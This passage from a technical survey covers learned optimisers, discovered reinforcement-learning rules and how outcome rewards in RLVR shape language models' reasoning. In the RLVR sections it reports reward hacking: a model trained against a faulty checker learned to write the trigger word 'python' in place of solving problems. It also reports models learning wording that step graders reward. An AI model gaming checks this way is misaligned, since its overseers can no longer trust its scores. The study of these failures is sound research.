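The main test was VeLOdrome, a set of 83 tasks that a single chip can finish in under an hour each. Metz and colleagues tried 15 learning rates for Adam and counted how many steps the best one needed to match the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. Adam needed more steps on all 83 tasks, more than 4 times as many on about half, and more than 16 times as many on 14%. On over 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of NAdamW, a more flexible relative of Adam.

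The 83 tasks resembled the training tasks, though, and the results changed as the tasks moved further away:

- **Size.** VeLO fell behind tuned baselines on models above about 500 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned optimiser that used a quarter as much data per step.
- **Length.** Training had covered runs of up to 200,000 steps. On a network that predicts properties of materials, VeLO was far better than the tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps. For runs of 200,000 or more, it did worse than the baseline and also worse than its own shorter runs.
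- **Continuation.** VeLO has to know the planned number of steps in advance. When a run continued past that number with no adjustment, the loss tended to diverge slowly.
- **Reinforcement learning.** VeLO had no such tasks in its training set. With one training method, a simulated four-legged robot walked less well than with Adam, and with another it learned only to stand still.

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently tested VeLO on four larger workloads against five standard optimisers with default settings. VeLO did not consistently beat them. On ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, it had the lowest validation loss, but its training loss was 0.105, compared with 0.047 for Adam. The planned number of steps, which the user enters, also needed tuning. VeLO reached the training target on one workload only when this number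 was set to 75% of the allowed run, and on another only when it was set to 100%. Nobody could have predicted these results from an average over 83 tasks.

The two evaluations gave conflicting results on one workload, a graph network for molecules. It was the only one of six workloads where VeLO lost to Adam in the original paper, but the only one of four where VeLO had the lowest training loss in the later test. This may be because Adam got 20 tuning trials in the original paper and none in the later test.

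Later work has mostly limited what the learned part of the rule controls. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) meta-trained its rule in 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks that classify 8×8-pixel images. The program rescales each block's update to a standard size and multiplies it by a step size that the user chooses, so gradients of an unfamiliar size can't cause a huge step. The rule stayed stable on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a million times larger than its training tasks. It also trained an image model for 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than any run in its meta-training, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. However, the user has to tune the step size again. The main tests reported Celo2's best result from seven step sizes, whereas VeLO needs only one run.

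*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) tests a much larger increase in run length. Its optimiser trained on runs of 160 steps and still worked on held-out language tasks of 100,000 steps. However, a small held-out task can be a poor guide to larger ones. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) used a small image task to check its optimisers before trying them on larger tasks. Resuming earlier runs only rarely during meta-training generally worked better on the image task, but resuming them more often worked better on a language model with 124 million weights.

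### A reinforcement-learning rule discovered on games

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) learned an update rule for reinforcement learning on toy environments and transferred it to Atari video games. In 2025, Oh and colleagues published DiscoRL, a much larger version from the *disco rl* project, in *Nature*. Its network takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. Some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so the outer loop can discover which quantities are useful to predict.

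Oh and colleagues tested Disco57, a learning rule discovered on 57 Atari games, by training new agents with it on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They then added both sets to the training environments to discover a second rule, Disco103, so Disco103's scores on them are not evidence of transfer. They also tested both rules on three domains that were not used to discover either rule: Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes). Across the benchmarks, the rules beat the best existing methods or were competitive with them. The rules also worked for agents with many more weights and much more data than those used for discovery. Performance rose with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments and with the total amount of experience.

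In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) repeated the discovery procedure at the small end of that scale. Random neural networks determined how each of the 16 training games responded to actions, as well as part of its reward. Discovery took 225 million steps, compared with about 34 billion for Disco57. On four unused games from the same generator, agents trained with the new rule scored 96% of the way from random play to DQN, a standard algorithm that learns to predict the future reward of each action. Gaspard then tested the rule on six games designed by people, with five agents per method and 4 million steps each. The table gives mean scores, and higher is better.

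| Game | Rule before discovery | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Gaspard's rule beat its starting point on every game, so some of what it learned did transfer. But it covered only 19% to 65% of the distance from that starting point to DQN, far less than on the generated games. Gaspard can't tell whether more varied games or just more training would close the gap. Scores also varied widely between agents, which the means don't show. On Space Invaders, three agents scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34, worse than with the untrained rule.

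Disco103 did worse than DQN on two of the four Atari games in the table, even though all four were in its discovery set. Gaspard's agents were small networks that read the console's memory instead of the screen, and they trained for 4 million steps instead of the 20 million or more used in discovery. So a rule can do worse even on a game from its discovery set when the agent and the length of training change.

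Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, varied one condition at a time on small games. The learning rule Disco103 learned Catch, in which the player catches a falling ball, even when Luo multiplied every reward by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the rule's internal memory after each update, it learned the game only with factors from 1 to 1,000. On a normalised scale, Disco103 scored 0.94 to DQN's 0.77 on a version of Catch that never restarts, but 0.73 to DQN's 0.96 on a tracking task.

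Luo also reversed the controls halfway through training to see how quickly agents recovered. Disco103 led DQN by 0.516 in average score after the switch. Both methods learn partly from a buffer of past experience, but when Luo gave the buffers the same capacity, DQN led by 0.090. Much of Disco103's apparent advantage in adapting therefore came from how long each method kept outdated experience, not from the discovered rule.

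Oh and colleagues discovered the Disco103 rule with agents that acted alone. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used it for cooperative tasks, where a partner learns at the same time. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07 during training. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the original, untrained version of its partner, the pair scored 0.12 less than the two untrained agents had, so the agent itself had become slightly worse. Disco103 at first scored below MAPPO, a hand-designed method, but overtook it with eight times as much training. In a cooking game, MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners.

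All of these tests evaluate particular discovered rules, not how reliably the discovery process finds good ones. Gaspard ran discovery only once. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares several discovery methods but also runs each only once per algorithm, and describes this as standard practice because the outer loop takes so much compute.

### Fallback steps that guarantee convergence

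Held-out tests also can't show that an optimiser converges (eventually settles at a solution), because every test run is finite. VeLO's results on the materials network looked excellent until the runs became longer. A safeguard can guarantee convergence without any knowledge of how the learned rule works. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) describes safeguarding as checking each learned update against a convergence criterion and taking a safe, conventional step if the update fails.

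Suppose the gradient of the loss f never changes by more than L times the distance moved. *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (2022) proves that a gradient step of size α/L then lowers f by at least (α/L)(1 − α/2)‖∇f‖², which is ‖∇f‖²/(2L) for α = 1. A simple safeguard accepts a learned update only if it lowers f by at least that much, and otherwise takes the gradient step.

For example, let f(w) = w² with w = 3, and take L = 4, which is larger than necessary but valid. The gradient is 6, so the loss has to fall by at least 36/8 = 4.5, from 9 to 4.5 or less. If the learned rule proposes w = −5, the loss would be 25, so the program rejects it and moves to 3 − 6/4 = 1.5, where the loss is 2.25. It would accept w = 1, where the loss is 1.

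Every step now lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L), whichever update the program takes. The loss can't fall below its minimum f*, so the decreases add up to at most f(w₀) − f*, where w₀ is the starting point. After T steps, the smallest squared gradient so far is therefore at most 2L(f(w₀) − f*)/T, and the gradient shrinks towards zero. If f is convex with a single lowest point, w approaches that point. These results hold for any learned rule, even one that proposes random moves.

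Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, prove convergence for a wider range of convex problems. Their safeguard takes little compute, and they intend it to activate only when the learned updates would perform poorly or diverge, so that the program keeps most of the speed gained by learning.

The guarantee is weaker for neural networks. Their losses are not convex, so a gradient that goes to zero shows only that the optimiser has reached a stationary point, which may not be a good solution. The constant L is usually unknown, and each training step measures the loss on a small sample of the data, so the check is unreliable. A safeguard also does not make the learned rule any better on unfamiliar tasks. If the program rejects every proposal, the user gets ordinary gradient descent plus the extra computation for the checks.

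Learned updates that are forced into a form covered by classical proofs tend to perform like hand-designed ones. *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize* (2024) avoids this restriction by using a PAC-Bayes bound to show that the properties a convergence proof needs on the training problems also hold on new ones. Like Amit and Meir's bound, this guarantee is probabilistic and applies only to problems from the same source as the training problems.

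## What outcome rewards reinforce in reasoning models

A language model's reasoning strategies can't be separated from the model that uses them, unlike a learned update rule such as Disco103. RLVR shapes these strategies with an outcome reward, which depends on whether the final answer passes a check, not on the steps that led to it.

### Eight attempts at one question

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes three common ways to check answers. For mathematics and logic, a program extracts the final answer from a marked place in the response and compares it with a reference answer. For code, the checker runs the model's program and gives credit only if every test passes. For science questions, where correct answers vary more in wording, a small language model decides whether the response agrees with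 the reference. In all three cases, the reward is either 1 or 0.

GRPO turns these rewards into a training signal in four steps:

1. The model samples a group of attempts at one question.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
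4. The program applies the advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt. A positive advantage makes each token more likely in the context where it appeared, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the group has eight attempts and two are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and a wrong one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The fewer attempts succeed, the larger the push for each success:

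| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose the question is to reduce 16/64 to lowest terms. One of the two correct attempts divides both numbers by 16 and gets 1/4. The other crosses out the 6 in both numbers and also gets 1/4. Crossing out digits is invalid (it turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3), but the tokens for that step get the same +1.73 as those for the valid division. If one of the six wrong attempts divides correctly but miscopies the result as 1/5, the tokens for its valid division get −0.58.

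### How often correct answers rest on faulty reasoning

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade each step of 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to questions from a common RLVR training set. Of the 388 solutions with a correct answer, half contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of all their steps were wrong. In the solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct. The grader found no wrong step in 18 solutions whose final answer was wrong, so either it missed an error or the answer check was at fault.

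Stronger models seem to do better. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the solutions, two language models debated all 237, and the lead author settled the disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. In 22 of these, the answer did not depend on the false step, because the model corrected it later, made it in a side remark, or made a slip that did not change the requested result.

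In the other two cases, the argument itself was wrong. One question asked whether a violin mute raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. The answer is correct, but the reason is that the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the physicists and the language models disagreed about one time in five on whether a solution contained an error.

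Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, counted correct answers that a model reached by guessing, searching or enumerating instead of by a derivation that experts would accept. A panel of three language models audited 3,528 solutions by eleven models in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The share of correct answers that came from such shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. Among all solutions, right or wrong, shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of those for textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam.

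In physics, Yeadon and colleagues tested three models, and the panel found shortcuts in 7% to 11% of the models' solutions. The two audits can both be right, because a model can guess an answer and check it against the problem without writing anything false. Some shortcuts even prove that the answer is correct. One problem was to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers and multiplied runs of primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the intended number theory, but the matching product proves the answer because every whole number has only one prime factorisation.

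The panel also makes mistakes. On 300 solutions labelled by PhD-level experts, it missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their shortcut rates as lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. But about a third of those 300 solutions used shortcuts. For a model that rarely uses them, the same false-alarm rate would make the panel's count too high.

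They also told three of the strongest models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to abstain. As the instructions became stricter, the shortcut rate fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%, while abstentions rose from zero to 22.5%. The share of answers that were correct and properly derived also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so the models mostly had no derivation to replace the shortcuts with.

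These audits grade the written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found that in 19 of 40 tasks the answer depended less on the written reasoning after RLVR than before.

### Gains from random rewards

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a model can improve even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

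These gains are surprising given the GRPO formula. If a coin toss decides the reward, a good attempt and a bad one are equally likely to get +1.73, so the updates cancel on average. The gains must come from something other than the information in the reward, and researchers have proposed three explanations.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. A token with probability 0.9 can rise by a factor of at most 1.11, since a probability can't exceed 1, so the upper limit never affects it, but the lower limit still restricts decreases. Tokens the model already prefers can therefore become more likely even under random rewards. On this account, training amplified the model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to work well.

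*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems were in the model's earlier training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The same researchers built a generator of new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that correct rewards produced sustained gains on these problems, while random and wrong rewards did not.

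Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give a third account in *Exploration vs. Exploitation*. They find that clipping has too small an effect to matter, also see gains on models outside the Qwen family, and think the strength of the starting model explains the results.

Later work supports contamination as part of the explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same memorisation pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B but not in LLaMA or OLMo. It also found a small gain on LiveMathBench that memorisation does not explain. The same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, possibly because training made the layout of the solutions more consistent.

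Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, since the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. A higher benchmark score after RLVR therefore does not show that the reward taught the model anything. They recommend adding a random-reward run as a control and testing on problems newer than the model. They also recommend using more than one model family, because 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model.

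### Credit for each token

GRPO treats all the tokens in one attempt alike, but training averages over many attempts, which can separate good steps from bad ones. If all eight attempts in the example begin with the same phrase, the pushes on it add up to 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. If four attempts share a step and one of them succeeds, the pushes on that step also cancel, because its success rate is the same as the whole group's. A step that appears in both correct attempts and one wrong one gets a net push of about +2.9.

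Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, make this argument exact. Let p(s) be the probability that the model, continuing from the text s, ends with a correct answer. The token at position t turns the text s_t into s_(t+1), and changes the chance of success by

Δp_t = p(s_(t+1)) − p(s_t).

Over a whole attempt, these changes add up to R − p(s₀), where R is the reward and s₀ is the question alone. If the model solves the question a quarter of the time, the changes in a correct attempt add up to 0.75. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.433 gives the attempt's advantage of +1.73 again.

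Their first proposition concerns actor-critic methods, which estimate an advantage for every token. The advantage of each token equals Δp_t, and the gradient of the expected reward J is

∇J = E[ Σ Δp_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ],

where the sum runs over positions t, and π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the model gives to token a_t after the text s_t. The second proposition is that GRPO, which never estimates anything for a single token, has nearly the same expected gradient:

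E[GRPO gradient] ≈ ∇J / √(p(s₀)(1 − p(s₀))).

The proof fixes one token position and averages the reward over every possible continuation, which gives p(s_(t+1)), the probability of success after that token. The probability before the token, p(s_t), doesn't depend on which token is chosen, so its contribution to the gradient averages to zero. Only the change, Δp_t = p(s_(t+1)) − p(s_t), remains.

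Both propositions assume that the reward is 0 or 1 and depends only on the final answer, and that the text so far and the next token fully determine the next state. The second also assumes independent attempts and a large group. Sampling error shrinks only as one over the square root of the group's size, which matters for real groups of eight or sixteen. The derivation also leaves out clipping, to which Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards. With random rewards every Δp_t is zero, so the propositions predict no learning.

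Pang and Wang use the result to explain how outcome rewards can favour one strategy over another. They treat reasoning as a search that narrows a set of candidate answers. Finding a correct answer takes log₂(candidates / correct answers) bits of information, which is about 10 bits when three digits are unknown and only one combination is correct.

Suppose the model would otherwise guess at random among the remaining candidates. Working out the first digit of a three-digit combination raises its chance of success from 0.001 to 0.01, the second digit raises it to 0.1, and the third to 1. Trying one full combination and rejecting it raises the chance only from 1/1,000 to 1/999, an increase of about 0.000001. Derivation therefore receives far more credit per step than enumeration. Each digit provides the same 3.3 bits of information, but the third receives a hundred times as much credit as the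 first.

In Pang and Wang's experiments on string puzzles, changes to the training tasks encouraged derivation, as expected. But a model that derived its answers on familiar puzzles often went back to enumeration on harder ones.

A strategy that is effective in this sense can still be unsound. Credit depends on how often the current model succeeds on the training questions. If those questions asked whether numbers up to 340 are prime, a model that correctly applied the rule "n divides 2^n − 2" would always succeed, and its reasoning would earn full credit. The invalid method for fractions would lose credit only if the training set contained enough fractions like 13/39, on which it fails.

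Some steps also matter for soundness without affecting the chance of success. Suppose a model has found a question's only solution by guessing and checking. Proving that no other solution exists leaves the chance of a correct answer at 1, so Δp is zero and the proof receives no credit. If attempts have a length limit, the extra text can reduce the chance of finishing. Outcome rewards therefore do little to reinforce ruling out alternatives, which is the step missing from many of the shortcuts that Ren and colleagues found.

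Finally, outcome rewards reinforce whatever the checker accepts, even if it is wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues (2026) in which the checker wrongly accepted responses containing the trigger word "python". The model learned to write the word, and its true accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did not spread, because its advantage over solving the problem was too small. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on that advantage and on how often the model initially produced the trigger, much as the credit formula implies.

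### Scoring steps and requiring proofs

The most direct remedy is to reward steps as well as answers. Xie and colleagues give a language model a checklist of good practices and known mistakes for each question, and the model ties each item to one step of an attempt. They then compare that step's score with the scores at the same step in the other attempts, normalise it as GRPO normalises rewards, and add the result to the ordinary advantage for that step's tokens only.

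The method is weakest against mistakes that the model makes often. In the group of eight with two correct, suppose one of the correct attempts makes a listed mistake at step 3, and the grader scores step 3 in all eight attempts on that item alone. If no other attempt makes the mistake, its normalised score is −2.65. Adding the outcome advantage of +1.73 gives the step −0.91, so training discourages it. If two of the eight make the mistake, its score is −1.73 and the total is zero. If three make it, the score is −1.29 and the step gets +0.44 in the correct attempt, so training reinforces it.

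On six mathematics benchmarks, the method raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 69.0% for a single checklist score per response and 67.3% for outcome rewards alone. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the grader accepted the steps behind every correct answer, while the single-score version had two correct answers with a wrong step, though two cases are weak evidence. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) tested different mixtures of step and answer rewards on small models. Putting 90% of the reward on steps and 10% on the answer gave the best score for logical validity, but it was only 0.60 on 45 questions.

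These methods depend on the grader, and graders miss more errors in solutions with correct answers, which are the solutions outcome rewards reinforce. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on mathematics solutions in which people had marked the errors. The model detected 93.5% of the errors when the final answer was wrong and 83% when it was right. Giving graders the correct answer does not seem to help with solutions that already reach it. When Yeadon and colleagues gave it to eight models checking the physics solutions, detection rose by 30 percentage points on solutions with wrong answers. On solutions with a correct answer and a faulty step, it fell by 8 points, which is within the margin of error.

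A wrong reference answer can make models much less likely to catch errors in a solution. When Yeadon and colleagues told seven of the models that a solution's incorrect answer was the known correct one, the models flagged an error 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. Of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective.

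A model can also learn phrasing that the grader rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model against a step-scoring model and then rephrased its responses. The rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, so a large part of the gain had come from wording.

Formal checking partly removes the fallible grader. In JURY-RL, the most common answer in a group of attempts earns a reward only if the system can prove it in Lean. Gupta and Joshi report that this matched training with true reference answers when averaged over nine benchmarks (35.40 against 35.56 in one case). However, the system must first translate the answer into a formal statement, and its precision was 84.5%, so about one in six accepted answers was wrong. The proof also covers only the answer, not the reasoning in the attempts. An attempt that simplified 16/64 by crossing out the 6s would still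 earn a reward, because 1/4 is provably correct.

Requiring a full written proof closes this gap if the grading is strict. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a Nemotron system that officially entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Official graders gave it 30 out of 42 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point out of seven on each of the other two. The system's internal verifier and a separate jury of models had both given the proofs of those two problems much more credit. Training on such verdicts would have reinforced flawed proofs. Suitable training data is also scarce. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that datasets such as NuminaMath contain proof problems but offer no way to grade the proofs.

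When proofs are written in Lean, the outcome check covers every step, but the formal statements can still be faulty. Gupta and Joshi report 4,833 findings from an audit of five Lean benchmarks, including vacuous statements that inflate scores and unprovable ones that lower them. Even when a statement is correct, its proof verifies one answer and doesn't show whether the strategy that produced it will work on other problems.

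## Controlled tests of procedures learned by reinforcement learning

Researchers can measure how well a strategy learned through RLVR transfers by training a model on one narrow family of problems and then testing it on versions changed in known ways. These experiments also bear on the dispute over whether RLVR teaches language models new procedures or only makes them use familiar ones more often.

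### Many attempts at one question

The dispute turns on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability s, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k,

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its questions. Two models can swap places as k grows. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and before RLVR a model answers each one correctly in 5% of attempts. After RLVR it answers 70 of them correctly in 90% of attempts and never answers the other 30. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 63%, but its pass@128 has fallen from 99.9% to 70%.

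*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models (the same models before RLVR) overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

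The base model could solve almost every AIME 2024 problem that the trained model could solve. It also assigned a high probability to the text of the trained model's solutions. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, a model that had learned to imitate solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, stayed clearly ahead of its own base model as k grew. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR stays within the base model's existing abilities, while imitating a stronger model can add new ones.

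More attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to questions that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model produced a fully correct solution for 24 of 25 such questions and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, leaving out one unclear case, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. So guessing explains little of the result at these values of k.

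Pass@128 matters more to users who can check answers automatically, with Lean or a test suite. They can sample 128 attempts and keep one that passes, so the base model may serve them better. Users without a checker see a single answer, which RLVR makes more likely to be right.

### Rare solutions and missing ones

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models were not trained for long enough. ProRL, a 2025 training method by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, extends GRPO to much longer runs and adds measures that stop the model from settling too early on a few kinds of response. Liu and colleagues reported that it expanded the range of problems a small model could solve, especially on puzzles where the base model did poorly.

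Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, work out what an idealised version of RLVR can do. Let c be the probability that the base model answers a given question correctly. Suppose training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The best possible result multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, and the new chance of success is

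e^β·c / (1 − c + e^β·c),

where β is the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. Take e^β = 1,000. A success rate of 0.1% becomes 50%, one in a billion becomes one in a million, and zero stays zero.

In this idealised version, RLVR can make a rare solution common but can't create one that the base model would never produce. But a language model assigns every possible string of tokens a probability above zero, so whether a procedure is "new" to the model is a matter of degree.

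The formula also never lowers the chance of success, so it can't explain why trained models fail questions that their base models could solve. It treats each question separately, but real training changes one set of weights for all questions. An update that helps with one question can therefore hurt another, which is a likely cause of these failures.

Wu and colleagues then counted those losses by comparing each trained model with its reference model, question by question, on about 3,000 questions in mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual knowledge. They counted a question as solved if at least one attempt passed, and in most comparisons they allowed 1,024 to 8,192 attempts per question.

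| Model after RLVR | Solved before and after | Solved only after | Solved only before |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion weights | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of these changes are due to chance, since a question that a model solves on average once in 8,192 attempts will go unsolved in more than a third of samples of that size. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it could easily explain 16 against 23 in the last row, but not 48 against 175.

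The possibility of lucky guesses also makes the mathematics results at such large budgets doubtful. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 uniformly random guesses would include the right one for more than 99.9% of questions. The reference model for Skywork-OR1 solved all 30 questions of AIME 2025 at that budget, but this is weak evidence of its reasoning ability. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks that check only the final answer can distort the counts in this way.

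ProRL's results on individual puzzles show how hard it is to tell whether a model rarely solves a problem or cannot solve it at all. On a set of questions about dice, the base model solved none with up to four attempts each, while the ProRL model solved 18% with one. The base model solved 32% with 128 attempts and all of them with 8,192. On a task about counting legs, the ProRL model solved 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model solved 30% and the base model 40%. The ProRL model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested on three other tasks, including one-dimensional pattern puzzles and colouring a 20-point network so that no connected points share a colour.

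Further training need not make a model lose questions it could solve before. Wu and colleagues trained one 7-billion-weight model on the same data in two ways, with RLVR and with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given solutions. On Minerva, the RLVR model scored 40.8% with one attempt and the fine-tuned model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the RLVR model reached 55.2%, the fine-tuned model 66.9%, and the model before either training 63.2%.

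### Puzzles in an invented language

If a benchmark mixes many kinds of question, nobody can be sure what the base model had already seen. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using problem families written for the study, called DELTA. The main one comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots.

Each robot carries a row of coloured tapes. A factory is a network whose nodes are pullers, which remove the front tape and route the robot according to that tape's colour, and painters, which add a tape at the end. The original solutions existed only as images, so Sun and colleagues invented a text language for factories and wrote new puzzles for it. In the HAS family of puzzles, the model has to write a factory that accepts a robot exactly when its tapes contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue,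 blue. The robot's position in the factory has to record how much of the sequence has appeared.

The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary GRPO got nowhere, because it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Sun and colleagues got past this in two stages:

1. **Partial credit.** The reward was the share of a puzzle's test robots that the factory sorted correctly. Scores rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of factories passing every test.
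2. **All or nothing.** Starting from a model warmed up with partial credit, the reward was 1 if the factory passed every test and 0 otherwise. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%. Then it rose abruptly, and the trained model ended up solving the whole family.

The second stage is necessary because partial credit also rewards factories that ignore the pattern. For example, a factory that rejects every robot passes all the tests where rejection is correct. The first stage is also necessary because without it the model almost never produced a success for the strict reward to reinforce.

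Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise after a long plateau "grokking". They saw it again on the same puzzles with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family. Qwen3-4B also showed it on puzzles about repeating patterns, although its performance there collapsed when training continued past the peak.

Partial credit doesn't always work. On PREPEND, a harder family in the same language, the partial score rose a little and then leveled off, and no factory passed every test at any point in training.

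An alternative is a curriculum, a series of training tasks that leads up to the hard ones. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on simple Manufactoria puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. The model then nearly mastered HAS if it had trained on the family about repeating patterns, but made little progress if it had trained on the other, which required treating the tapes as binary numbers and comparing them with a threshold. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't determine whether an intermediate family helps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also supports curricula in the dispute, since its full title ends "Beyond the Base Model".

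These results contradict the claim that RLVR can't take a model beyond what its base model can do. The evidence that the base model lacked the skill is strong but not conclusive. It failed all 128 attempts at each of the family's 100 test puzzles, which puts its average success rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. The base model that eventually solved every dice question had already solved a third of them within 128 attempts, so the evidence of inability is much stronger for HAS. But 12,800 attempts are too few to distinguish a success rate of zero from one in a million.

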